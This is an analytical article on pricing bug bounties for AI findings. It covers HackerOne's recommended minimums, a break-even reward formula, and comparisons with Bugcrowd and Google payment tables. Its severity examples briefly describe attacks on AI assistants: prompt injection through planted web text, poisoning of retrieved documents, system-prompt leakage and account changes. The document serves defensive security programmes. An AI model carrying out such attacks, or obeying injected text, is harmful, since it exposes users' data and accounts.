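# Setting bounty payments for AI findings: prior testing, setup cost and hardening

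## Bounty tables, AI findings and a researcher's break-even reward

A bug bounty is a payment that an organisation makes to an outsider who finds a flaw in one of its systems and reports it privately. The organisation's offer to pay, which may be standing or time-limited, is called its programme. The outsiders are called "researchers" or "hackers", and many organisations reach them through a platform, which is a company that hosts programmes for others, such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti. Google and GitHub have each paid for flaws in their ordinary software for more than a decade. Programmes for AI systems are newer and patchier. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a programme that pays, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in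 their policies.

An organisation opening a bounty programme has to set prices before it knows what researchers will find. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for its customers, recommends minimum payments for AI findings, with higher minimums for a system that has undergone extensive testing, takes a complex setup to test, or is significantly hardened (has defences that make a working attack harder to produce). HackerOne sells the service it advises on, and the guide does not show how it arrived at the figures, so its advice is weaker evidence than a company's published offer. A published offer may still differ from what the company pays, and neither offers nor payments show what paying more achieves.

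### From scope to payment

Every programme starts with a scope, which lists the systems open to testing (called assets) and the flaws that qualify. For an AI assistant, HackerOne suggests stating plainly what must not happen, for instance that the assistant should not access other users' data. It also advises listing findings that earn no bounty, such as harmless hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

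A researcher who finds something in scope writes a report with the steps to reproduce it. The report then goes to triage, where reports are checked, reproduced and ranked. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes a paid service in which an automated agent looks at each report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and can close it, ask for more information or pass it on. A human analyst then tries to validate the report. If it is valid, the analyst suggests a severity level and looks up the matching award in the programme's bounty table. The customer can still change the severity.

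Severity levels rank findings by potential harm, from critical through high and medium to low (P1 to P4 on Bugcrowd). Programmes usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that scores flaws from 0 to 10. The score does not always reflect what a business cares about, and HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* tell programmes to adjust for that. For example, a flaw that exposes many users' passport numbers to anyone on the internet should count as critical even if its CVSS score is lower.

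Normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A later report of the same flaw is a duplicate, and under HackerOne's *Report States* the label also covers flaws that the organisation already knew about. Google's first reward criteria for AI products likewise excluded issues it already knew of (Google, 2023). One exception is in *HackerOne Process*, GitLab's internal handbook page, which gives a later reporter who demonstrates a higher impact the difference between the new severity's award and the old one. Still, a researcher can do sound work for a week and earn nothing. They may also be unable to check why, because under HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* the programme decides whether a later reporter may read the original report.

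Reports also change a researcher's reputation score on the platform. HackerOne adds 7 points for a resolved flaw, and subtracts 5 for a report with no valid, reproducible issue and 10 for spam. Programmes use such scores to decide whom to admit, so a careless report can limit a researcher's access to them as well as waste the hours spent on it.

### What a published amount promises

A bounty table lists what a programme pays for a valid finding at each severity level. HackerOne lets a programme use fixed values or ranges, and set different tables for different assets.

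A fixed amount for each severity level is the easiest to interpret. GitHub (2026) switched its public programme to fixed amounts from 27 July 2026: $250 for low, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. It said that ranges "create uncertainty for researchers and overhead for our team". HackerOne similarly warns in *Importance of Bounty Tables* that advertising $1,000 to $3,000 for a critical flaw leads every finder to hope for $3,000.

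A minimum commits the payer to at least that amount and sets no upper limit. GitHub's table for its invited researchers lists "$30,000+" for critical findings, and HackerOne's recommended AI payments are also minimums. A maximum, which press coverage often gives as "up to" a figure, gives a researcher little idea of the likely payment. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* give different maximums for the same programme. The figures differ because base rewards stop at $20,000, but multipliers for novelty and report quality can raise a single reward to $30,000, according to a passage of Google's announcement reproduced by VPNHub, a minor website.

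Contest prizes work differently again, because participants share the advertised sum. HackenProof, which runs code-auditing contests, weights each finding by 0.9^(N − 1) / N, where N is the number of people who submitted it. A sole finder gets a weight of 1, two finders of the same flaw get 0.45 each, and three get 0.27 each. HackenProof's *Judging / Triaging* confirms that duplicates still earn something, but the payment for a finding depends on what everyone else submitted.

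Actual payments can be far below headline rewards. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, cites a $101,010 reward for running one's own code through a flaw in Google Search. It also reports that Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, an average of at most about $24,300 each for a year's findings. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* gives an average payment of $1,090 across the company's whole platform in the year to June 2025. These low averages don't show that programmes underpay, because most findings may be minor.

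### AI security and AI safety findings

An AI security finding is a flaw that lets an attacker use an AI system to access data or accounts, or take actions, that should be off limits to them. Suppose a researcher opens two test accounts with an online shop, logs in to one, and gets the shop's AI assistant to reveal the delivery date of an order placed from the other. The test harms nobody, but an attacker could use the same trick on a stranger's order.

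An AI safety finding is a way to make an AI system produce content or behaviour that its operator has ruled out as harmful. HackerOne gives a mild example, in which a prompt gets an image generator to draw a picture containing blood although the operator forbids it. No account is compromised and no data leaks. HackerOne suggests paying by "flag", a fixed sum for reaching a defined forbidden result ($250 in the example), because many prompts can lead to the same picture.

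Companies draw the line between security and safety differently, so a programme's name is a poor guide to which findings it pays for. OpenAI (2026) runs separate programmes for the two and accepts prompt injection under safety, although it is a security finding by the definitions above. In a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted, for example on a web page, hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it leak information or take a harmful action. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. The safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk.

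Safety findings are also much less likely to be payable. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, flaws defined by an ordinary security goal, such as keeping customers' data apart, were in scope in 91% of mentions. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, and hallucination in 1 of 7. These counts are small and come only from companies that mentioned the subject. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained that it leaves jailbreaks out because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, and because it is hard to tell one jailbreak from another under a rule that pays the first reporter. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover its older programme for product abuse, state more generally that a security flaw is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas a risk of abuse is often part of the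 feature itself, and the operator can only limit it.

### The break-even reward

Whether a given table will attract anyone depends on what a search costs and how often it pays. Say a researcher values an hour of work at w dollars and expects a search to take h hours. Before testing can begin there may be a setup cost of s dollars, for a subscription or a device, or for time spent getting access (priced at the same hourly rate). Let p be the chance that the search ends in a valid finding that nobody else reported first. The search costs w × h + s whatever happens, and a reward of R brings in p × R on average. Setting the two equal gives the break-even reward, the smallest payment at which expected earnings cover expected cost:

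R = (w × h + s) / p

The base case assumes w = $60, h = 20, s = 0 and p = 0.25. These numbers were chosen for round arithmetic and don't come from data. The search costs $1,200, so the break-even reward is $1,200 / 0.25 = $4,800. On average, the researcher is paid for one search in four, and that payment has to cover the cost of all four.

In this case each extra hour of searching adds $240 to the break-even reward and each extra dollar of setup cost adds $4, because the researcher pays for every attempt but earns a reward on only one in four. Halving p doubles the break-even reward to $9,600.

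Each of HackerOne's three reasons for paying more acts mainly on one term. Prior testing removes the easy flaws and so lowers p, a laborious setup raises s, and hardening raises h. But for a researcher who gives up on a hardened system after 20 hours, hardening effectively lowers p. A laborious setup may also keep rivals away, which raises p for those who complete it.

Economists use the same comparison in their models of bounties. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), people decide whether to make a costly search that has a set probability of finding each bug and winning its prize. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models researchers who join a programme only while the expected payoff covers the cost of taking part. The paper counts platform rules among those costs. For example, a compulsory working demonstration adds hours, and a deposit that the platform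 may keep puts money at risk.

A real bounty table has several severity levels, and a researcher starting a search doesn't know which one a finding will fall under. The expected reward to compare with the $1,200 is therefore each level's payment multiplied by its chance, added up over the levels. The table below splits the 25% chance of success across GitHub's levels. It uses GitHub's actual payments, but the chances are again assumptions.

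| Severity level | Assumed chance | Public table | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1% | $10,000 | $30,000+ |
| High | 4% | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 10% | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| Low | 10% | $250 | $1,000 |
| Expected earnings per search | | $525 | $1,950 or more |

On these assumptions, payments under the public table fall well short of the cost of a search, even though those for high and critical findings both exceed $4,800. Payments under the table for invited researchers comfortably cover the cost. Because most findings are minor, the middle and lower payments in a table can matter as much as the highest.

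### What the formula leaves out

The break-even reward for an asset varies by researcher, because an expert may have a higher p and a lower h than a beginner, and usually a higher w as well. The formula also treats each search as a fresh start, although hours spent learning one company's systems carry over to the next search there. Finally, it does not account for risk. With p at 0.25, about 32% of researchers who make four searches will be paid for none of them.

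People who value reputation and enjoyment will search for less money than the formula implies. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) add the value of recognition to the bounty when they model a researcher's payoff. In their model, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the best cash payment for a severe flaw by 50 cents.

The largest omission is the buyer. A programme has its own ceiling, the loss that a fix avoids. If fixing a flaw spares the organisation an expected $3,000, then a $4,800 payment is a bad purchase, before even counting the cost of triage. Gal-Or and colleagues work out the payment B that maximises a vendor's profit when researchers and criminals race for the same severe flaw:

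B = ½ [L + (a / b) W − r] − ½ × [(m + n)(m + n − 1) / m] × (a / K)

L is the vendor's loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, W is the criminal's expected gain, and r is the value of recognition to the researcher. There are n researchers and m criminals, and the weights a and b measure how costly effort is for each group, respectively. K is the probability that a severe flaw remains. As testing lowers K, the subtracted term grows and the best payment falls.

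That conflicts with HackerOne's advice to pay more for a well-tested asset. HackerOne's advice is about keeping an offer competitive for researchers, while the equation is about what a report is worth to the vendor. The equation also assumes a fixed number of researchers, so none leave when the odds worsen, and it is theoretical, with no payment data to support it. There is still a conflict, because testing lowers p, which raises the payment a researcher needs, and also lowers what the vendor should be willing to pay. If the researcher needs more than the vendor should be willing to pay, a higher bounty table is no longer worth the money, and the vendor would do better to cut the researcher's costs.

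## HackerOne's recommended minimum payments for AI findings

Few organisations can estimate the inputs to the break-even formula for their own AI system, so many will start from someone else's figures. HackerOne recommends two tables of minimum payments. The base table is for AI assets with some security and safety controls, and the higher table is for assets that have been extensively tested or need a complex setup to test.

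| Severity level | Base table | Higher table | Difference | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 2 |
| High | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | 2.5 |
| Medium | $750 | $2,000 | $1,250 | about 2.7 |
| Low | $200 | $500 | $300 | 2.5 |

HackerOne adds that significantly hardened assets "may warrant a higher reward tier". It gives no figures for that tier and doesn't explain how to tell a significantly hardened asset from one with ordinary controls. It also doesn't say whether an asset that is both well tested and laborious to set up should pay more than the higher table. Safety findings are paid separately, at a fixed amount per flag.

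Programmes don't have to follow either table. The smallest payment the platform accepts is $50, according to HackerOne's *Awarding Bounties*. Its *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, which describes itself as unenforced guidance, recommends objective bounty tables with concrete examples but gives no amounts. Formerly, under HackerOne's *Program Levels*, any programme that wanted the second-level badge had to pay roughly $150, $500, $1,500 and $3,000 or more for low, medium, high and critical findings respectively. Programmes now state their commitments on their own security pages instead.

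### What an untested asset should pay

In 2025, HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, the earlier version of the guide, recommended the base table for an asset with some security controls and "some baseline level of testing". The 2026 version broadens this condition by adding safety controls and dropping the testing requirement. It also cuts the low payment from $250 to $200. The condition for the higher table barely changed, from "thoroughly tested and/or requires an onerous testing setup" to extensive testing or a complex setup. HackerOne doesn't explain these changes.

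Under the 2025 wording, the base table did not apply to a new chatbot that had a content filter and account checks but that nobody had yet tried to break. Under the 2026 wording it does, so a critical finding in that chatbot should earn at least $5,000. Neither version covers a chatbot with no controls and no testing, and HackerOne gives no amounts for one.

The break-even formula suggests that researchers would search an untested asset for less. If the chance of success were 50% instead of the base case's 25%, the break-even reward would fall from $4,800 to $2,400. The organisation can also afford to pay more, because in the model by Gal-Or and colleagues the best payment rises with the probability that a severe flaw remains. A wide range of prices would therefore suit both sides. The bottom of that range is usually better for the organisation, because an untested system may produce many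 findings at once. If the first month brought 2 critical, 5 high, 10 medium and 20 low findings, the base table would cost $31,500 and HackerOne's old general minimums would cost $21,500.

Many of those findings would cost less to discover in-house. A member of staff who spends an afternoon asking the chatbot for other customers' orders may save a $5,000 payment. After that testing, the old general minimums are a defensible opening offer, and the organisation can raise them if nothing serious turns up. HackerOne's *Bounty Autopilot* describes a similar approach, a setting that increases payments step by step for up to 90 days or until someone finds a high or critical flaw and the organisation fixes it. HackerOne intends it for programmes where flaws have become scarce, but rising payments could also help an organisation work out what to pay in a new programme. A researcher who has already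 found a flaw might hold it back to wait for a higher payment, although they may then lose the whole reward to a rival.

Starting with low payments makes less sense for a live system that already handles customers' data. Each extra week a critical flaw stays undiscovered could cost more than the few thousand dollars saved, so the organization running the system should probably pay the base table amounts from the first day.

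### From the base table to the higher one

The higher table pays 2.5 times the base amount for high findings ($5,000) and low findings ($500), and, after rounding, for medium findings ($1,875 before rounding). It pays only twice the base amount for critical findings ($10,000), so a critical finding is worth 2.5 times a high one in the base table but only twice as much in the higher table. In the 2025 version, the low payment also only doubled. GitHub's two tables follow a similar pattern, with invited researchers receiving 4 times the public amount for low and high findings, 3.75 times for medium ones, and at least 3 times for critical ones.

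How much a researcher gains from the step depends on the mix of findings. With the chances assumed earlier for GitHub's tables, a researcher earns an average of $225 per search under the base table and $550 under the higher one. At $60 an hour, those amounts cover just under 4 and just over 9 hours of work.

If testing lowers all four chances by the same proportion, the higher table makes up for a reduction of up to about 59%. If testing removes three-quarters of the findable flaws, a search under the higher table earns about $138 on average, less than the same researcher would have earned on the untested asset under the base table. If an asset is laborious to set up but no better tested, the extra $325 covers about five and a half hours of setup. HackerOne uses one table for both situations, though there is no particular reason for the right increase to be the same in each.

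### Severity examples and sample payments

A programme has to decide which findings are critical before it can apply a minimum payment for them. HackerOne gives examples and sample payments for each severity level, all unchanged since the 2025 version. Several examples involve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Others involve the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see.

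| Severity level | Examples | Sample payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker plants or overwrites retrieved documents, so that every user sees false or malicious content. An attacker gets the assistant to change another user's password or permissions. | $7,000 |
| High | A crafted prompt makes the assistant run administrative commands on another user's behalf, such as changing settings. The assistant reveals hidden system prompts or sensitive request headers. | $5,000 |
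| Medium | An attacker calls restricted internal functions without changing any data or settings. An attacker retrieves non-public documents without altering them. | $1,500 |
| Low | A leak reveals non-sensitive internal information, such as the model's original instructions. The assistant discloses sensitive information only about the current user. | $500 |

In general, a finding ranks higher if it lets an attacker change something instead of just reading it, and if it affects many users instead of one. In its lists of flaw types, HackerOne rates disclosing sensitive information about another user as medium and a broad disclosure as high. If the online shop's assistant revealed a stranger's delivery date, that would therefore be a medium finding, worth at least $750 under the base table. If the same trick exposed every customer's orders, the finding would be high and worth at least $2,000.

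Some of the boundaries between severity levels are unclear. A leaked system prompt appears under both high and low, with sample payments that differ by a factor of ten. The difference seems to depend on what the prompt contains. Instructions to be polite are harmless, but a password could give an attacker a way in. A programme that copies the examples without stating this distinction can expect disputes, and probably many of them, because valid reports of system prompt leakage grew by 557% in two years, according to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*. The distinction between changing a user's password (critical) and changing a user's settings (high) is also unclear, because changing the settings may be enough to take over the account if they include the email address for password recovery.

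HackerOne's sample payments match neither of its recommended tables. The samples for high ($5,000) and low ($500) findings equal the higher table's figures, but those for critical ($7,000) and medium ($1,500) findings fall between the two tables' figures. The samples therefore meet the base minimum at every level, but a programme that copied them for an extensively tested asset would pay $3,000 less than HackerOne's recommended minimum for a critical finding and $500 less for a medium one. HackerOne doesn't explain the mismatch, so organisations should treat the samples as illustrations and take their minimums from the tables.

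### The case for a published minimum

HackerOne's stated reason for the higher table is to "remain competitive", but it doesn't give a full argument for having minimums. A rough version of the argument would be that researchers can choose among many programmes, and a start-up's chatbot can take as long to search as a bank's, so an offer too low for the work involved will attract nobody skilled. By this reasoning, an organisation that cannot afford the minimum should narrow its scope or postpone the programme.

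There is good evidence that money influences which bug bounty programmes researchers choose. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones, as did higher rewards in the new programmes. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that when Google raised its rewards in July 2024, veteran researchers redirected their attention and new top researchers joined.

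Researchers also say that payment matters, though it isn't their first consideration. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 159 researchers rated the factors that affect their choice of programme. Scope came first, followed by expected reward and the bounty table. Scope's lead was modest, since under the paper's statistical model a researcher would rate it above the bounty table about 57% of the time. Still, a generous bounty table may not make up for a very small scope.

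The claim about budgets is right about costs. A sponsor can reduce a researcher's hours by providing accounts and documentation, but having little money doesn't reduce them. Poorer sponsors don't necessarily get poor results, though. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020. The median programme received four valid reports a month. Other things equal, a company at the 75th percentile of revenue received only about 0.05 more a month than one at the 25th percentile.

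The same paper is the best evidence that low offers still attract some skilled researchers. Sridhar and Ng estimate a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a 10% higher payment brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If that held for larger changes, doubling every payment would bring roughly 7% to 15% more. The typical payment in the data was about $367, so many researchers were working for far less than HackerOne now recommends for a medium AI finding.

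There are two reasons not to take this as proof that minimums are pointless. The data did not record how severe each flaw was, and Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the response to price for that reason. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that beginners care least about price and the best researchers care most. A low-paying programme could thus receive a steady flow of reports and still miss the flaws that only an expert would find. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, was less worried, because researchers need two or three years to build a strong reputation and poorer companies can hire talent on the way up. (One of the paper's two authors worked at HackerOne, which had an interest in showing that small companies benefit from bounties too.)

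Interviews by Akgul and colleagues suggest that people differ in which rows of a payment table matter to them. Three of the 24 interviewees specialised in severe flaws and cared mainly about large rewards for those. Another three looked mainly at the low and medium payments, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical flaw. Eight said something mattered more to them than money, and one looked for programmes that pay nothing, because flaws in those programmes are easier to find.

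Low offers probably lose experts before they lose everyone else, so the premise holds in a weaker form. That supports having some minimum, especially for high and critical findings, but not $5,000 in particular, because the break-even reward differs from asset to asset.

### Where the figures may come from

HackerOne could have shown data for its recommended minimums. It had already collected payment data from more than 500 programmes when it launched the customer pricing tool described in *How much is a bug worth?*. The tool shows the median payment for each severity level and what competitive and top programmes pay. HackerOne's annual reports contain similar benchmarks by industry.

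One of those benchmarks, for retail and e-commerce programmes, is close to the base table. HackerOne reports that these programmes' median payments in the year to June 2025 were $5,000 for critical findings, $2,000 for high, $500 for medium and $200 for low. Three of the four are identical to the AI minimums. This may be a coincidence, because HackerOne lists seven industries and most of the medians are round numbers. The old general minimums match the medians for computer software exactly, but programmes may have followed HackerOne's advice, rather than HackerOne basing its advice on what they paid. Neither match is evidence about AI assets specifically, since the benchmarks cover all kinds of findings. An organisation negotiating with HackerOne could reasonably ask what programmes with comparable AI assets have paid and how many researchers took part.

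HackerOne's commercial interest is another reason to want evidence for its recommended minimums. Customers paid HackerOne a fee equal to 20% of each bounty under its *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2016), so raising a critical payment from $5,000 to $10,000 would have raised the fee from $1,000 to $2,000. Those terms are ten years old and don't establish how HackerOne charges today. The commercial interest also doesn't show that the figures are inflated. Even a platform that takes a share of every payment has reason not to set minimums too high, because customers who can't afford the bounties will leave.

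### Weak reports

A guaranteed minimum may also attract people who submit guesses. Programmes have to check even the reports they don't pay for, and language models have made plausible reports very quick to write. Suppose a report takes five minutes to generate, or $5 of a researcher's time at $60 an hour. If a low-severity finding pays $200, the report is worth sending when it has at least a 2.5% chance of being accepted, and for a critical finding that pays $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Removing the low-severity payment would therefore not solve the problem, and it would deter researchers who rely on minor findings.

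Checking reports can become too much work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, ended its monetary rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with poor AI-generated reports, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Sophos, a security company, still offers up to $80,000 in its own programme.

Restricting who can take part is a less drastic remedy. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. An organisation worried about weak reports could offer HackerOne's minimums to invited researchers first, then open the programme to everyone once it knows how many reports its staff can check. GitHub runs a public and a private programme at the same time, and invites researchers who have consistently sent it good reports to the private one.

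## How AI payments compare with web-application payments

Whether $5,000 is a lot for a critical AI finding depends on what a similar flaw in an ordinary web application earns. Platforms have advised on web payments for longer than on AI payments, and the comparison changes considerably depending on which version of the advice is used. HackerOne's AI minimums for critical findings are 43% to 122% higher than the payments in an old Bugcrowd price list, but most of that gap disappears when Bugcrowd's later figures are used. In the payments HackerOne has reported, AI findings earned less than the average finding.

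### Bugcrowd's and Intigriti's advice on web applications

Bugcrowd has revised its recommended payments several times. Softpedia's *Bugcrowd Outlines Vulnerability Pricing Model* describes an early version that recommended $100 to $1,500 for organisations with basic security, $200 to $5,000 for those making progress, and $300 to $15,000 for advanced ones.

Bugcrowd's *Defensive Vulnerability Pricing Model* sets payments by severity level for five groups of assets. It is undated but probably comes from about 2019, since Bugcrowd says it draws on seven years of experience and on data gathered since 2012. It covers web and mobile applications, APIs (interfaces through which other programs use a service), desktop software and embedded devices, but not AI. Grant McCracken's undated Bugcrowd post, *Setting up your program reward ranges*, uses nearly the same groups but gives each a single range,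 from the lowest payment for a low-severity finding to the highest for a critical one.

| Assets | Low | Medium | High | Critical | McCracken's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested web apps | $125 | $400–600 | $1,000–1,200 | $2,100–2,500 | $150–2,500 |
| Moderately tested web apps; untested APIs and mobile apps | $150 | $600–750 | $1,500–1,800 | $3,100–3,500 | $200–4,500 |
| Well-tested web apps; moderately tested APIs and mobile apps | $200 | $750–1,000 | $1,800–2,100 | $4,500–5,000 | $250–6,500 |
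| Hardened web apps; well-tested APIs and mobile apps | $300 | $1,000–1,250 | $2,100–2,500 | $7,500–10,000 | $300–10,000 |
| Extremely hardened web apps, APIs and mobile apps | $500 | $1,500–2,000 | $4,500–5,000 | $10,000–20,000+ | $500–20,000+ |

The pricing model lists well-hardened web applications in both of its top two groups, so the table uses McCracken's labels for those rows. McCracken's figures are probably newer, since several are higher and none is lower. The post's worked example still uses $125 to $2,000 for the lowest range, which suggests Bugcrowd raised the listed amounts after the post was first published.

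A further Bugcrowd update puts critical findings at $5,000 to $20,000, according to a summary of the post by Matthias Held, a technical program manager at the company. The post dates from 2023 or later, since it cites statistics from that year. Bugcrowd says it based the new ranges on the most successful programmes on its platform, so they are targets rather than typical payments. The comparison doesn't show that the payments caused those programmes' success.

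In its pricing model, Bugcrowd also recommends higher payments for assets that hold sensitive data and for those that need significant setup, but does not say how much higher. It advises organisations with extremely advanced security, and those that want the best researchers, to double every payment. For setup, McCracken moves an asset up one range if researchers must own a particular product or live in a particular place, which raises the top payment for an untested web application from $2,500 to $4,500. McCracken also expects an asset to move up after a few months in a programme, as valid new findings become harder to make.

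Intigriti's *Bounty tiers*, a help page last revised in early 2025 or before, lists maturity, importance and barriers to testing as grounds for putting assets on different bounty tables. It gives no amounts. A company's most valuable systems go in Tier 1, and a catch-all domain full of marketing pages can go in Tier 3. New assets often start in Tier 2 or 3 and move to Tier 1 as they mature. Intigriti also has a "No Bounty" option, which lets researchers report something they find by chance without the penalty for an out-of-scope report. An organisation that isn't ready to pay for AI findings could list its chatbot under this option.

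HackerOne's three reasons for paying more for AI findings are therefore already used to set ordinary web payments. Any AI premium is the difference in payment between an AI system and a web application that are equally tested and hardened and take the same amount of work to set up.

### HackerOne's AI minimums against Bugcrowd's web prices

An asset under HackerOne's base table is probably most comparable to a moderately tested web application, and an asset under the higher table to a well-tested one. The table below compares both pairs using the older pricing model, and its last two rows repeat the comparison for critical findings using Bugcrowd's later figures.

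| Finding | AI base | Moderately tested web app | AI premium | AI higher | Well-tested web app | AI premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $5,000 | $3,100–3,500 | 43–61% | $10,000 | $4,500–5,000 | 100–122% |
| High | $2,000 | $1,500–1,800 | 11–33% | $5,000 | $1,800–2,100 | 138–178% |
| Medium | $750 | $600–750 | 0–25% | $2,000 | $750–1,000 | 100–167% |
| Low | $200 | $150 | 33% | $500 | $200 | 150% |
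| Critical (McCracken) | $5,000 | up to $4,500 | 11% or more | $10,000 | up to $6,500 | 54% or more |
| Critical (Held) | $5,000 | $5,000–20,000 | 0% or less | $10,000 | $5,000–20,000 | −50% to 100% |

With McCracken's figures, the premium for a critical AI finding over the top of each web range falls from 43% to 11% in the base table and from 100% to 54% in the higher one. With Held's figures, HackerOne's base payment equals the minimum Bugcrowd recommends for a critical finding, and the $10,000 payment is in the lower half of the range. Held's range isn't divided by how well tested the asset is, so it can't be used to determine whether a finding in a well-tested AI system still pays more than one in a well-tested website.

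Much of the apparent premium for AI findings therefore comes from comparing figures from different years. HackerOne's AI figures are from 2025 and 2026, and web prices had already risen a lot since the pricing model.

Every amount in HackerOne's base AI table falls within the range that Bugcrowd's older model gives for a well-tested web application, and every amount in the higher AI table falls within its range for an extremely hardened one. In effect, HackerOne prices AI assets one step up Bugcrowd's old scale in the base table and two steps up in the higher table. As with the retail medians, this may be a coincidence.

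The size of the AI premium depends as much on which type of target is used for comparison as on which year's prices are used. The base table no longer requires any prior testing, so it could be compared with the older model's price for an untested web application, which is $2,100 to $2,500 for a critical finding. The AI payment is then at least double. But an assistant that looks up orders and changes account settings arguably resembles an API more than a website, and Bugcrowd prices a moderately tested API like a well-tested web application. On that comparison, there is no clear premium in the base table. There is still one in the higher table for high-severity findings, at $5,000 compared with $2,100 to $2,500 for a well-tested API, but the payment for critical findings is at most a third higher.

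Bugcrowd's published offers for its own website and API are a useful check on payment advice. In April 2024, Bugcrowd offered up to $10,000 for a critical finding, up to $2,500 for a high one and up to $900 for a medium one, with low findings starting at $300. It reserved the right to double the reward for an especially interesting high or critical finding. In HackerOne's higher AI table, the minimum for critical findings equals Bugcrowd's maximum, while the minimums for high and medium findings are at least twice Bugcrowd's maximums. The AI premium therefore looks more solid for high and medium findings than for critical ones.

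McCracken suggests a reward pool of $20,000 for the first year of a programme with a moderate attack surface and some past testing. That would pay for eight critical findings at $2,500 each, four at HackerOne's base AI minimum, or two at its higher AI minimum.

### Google's offers for AI and ordinary flaws

Google publishes reward tables for both AI flaws and ordinary ones, so the two kinds of payment can be compared for the same buyer. If we instead compared advice from two platforms, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from the kind of asset or from the adviser. Google's general rules, as of February 2025, set rewards by what an attacker could do and how sensitive the affected site is. SecurityWeek gives the main amounts for the AI programme Google launched later that year, which divides products into flagship, standard and other.

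| What an attacker could do | Programme | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an AI product change a victim's account or data | AI | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Run code in a victim's browser session | General | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Extract sensitive data through an AI product | AI | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Reach personal or confidential user information | General | $31,337 | $20,000 | $13,337 |
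| Reach especially sensitive personal information | General | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 |
| Run code on Google's servers | General | $101,010 | $101,010 | $75,000 |

The payments in the first two rows are identical. The first row covers an AI flaw that Google calls a "rogue action". The second covers cross-site scripting, a common web flaw in which an attacker's code runs in a victim's browser as though it came from the site itself. In both cases the attacker acts with the victim's permissions, and Google pays no extra when the attack goes through an AI system.

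For data theft, the AI reward is lower in most comparisons. In the top tier, it is about half the general reward for ordinary personal information and 30% of the general reward for especially sensitive information. The tiers don't correspond exactly, though. Google's example of an ordinary flaw, which earns $13,337, lets someone extract a user's saved address from a google.com site. A flaw that exposed the same address through a flagship AI product could earn up to $15,000, or 12% more.

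These differences may overstate how much less a researcher earns for a flaw in an AI product. According to the announcement SecurityWeek quotes, a single Google panel "will issue the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables". A data leak that involves an AI assistant but also qualifies as an ordinary security flaw could therefore earn the larger of the two rewards.

The AI programme also has lower-paying categories. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports payments of up to $5,000 for flaws that let someone steal a model or that help with phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets). The general programme pays at least $5,000 for miscellaneous valid flaws on the two most sensitive groups of sites.

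Bonuses can raise the largest reward in both programmes by half, which widens the gap between the maximums to $151,515 for general findings and $30,000 for AI findings. The general rules also halve the reward for a poor report. The $151,515 is for running code on a server that handles Google account logins, while the AI rewards above are for attacks on individual users, so the gap between the maximums does not show that AI findings are underpaid.

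### What programmes have paid

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives totals for four invitation-only hacking events, from which a rough average follows.

| Event in 2025 | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo | 70+ | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale | 130 | $1,600,000 | about $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | about $4,900 |
| AI, Android, Cloud and others, Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 | about $5,300 |

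The AI event paid slightly more per report than the Las Vegas and Mexico City events, but less than half as much as the Cloud event. Some reports may have earned nothing, and the participants were hand-picked, so the averages are a poor guide to what an ordinary AI finding earns. Expert Insights reports that Google had paid over $430,000 in AI rewards by the time the AI programme launched. If that total includes the Tokyo event, nearly all the money came from that event rather than from everyday reports.

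HackerOne's 2024 report, compiled between June 2023 and August 2024, covers a much larger group of programmes. It gives average payments of $401 for AI safety reports and $689 in AI security programmes, which are 64% and 38% below the $1,116 average for findings of all kinds. These payments came before HackerOne's 2025 AI guidance, so they can't show whether programmes follow it.

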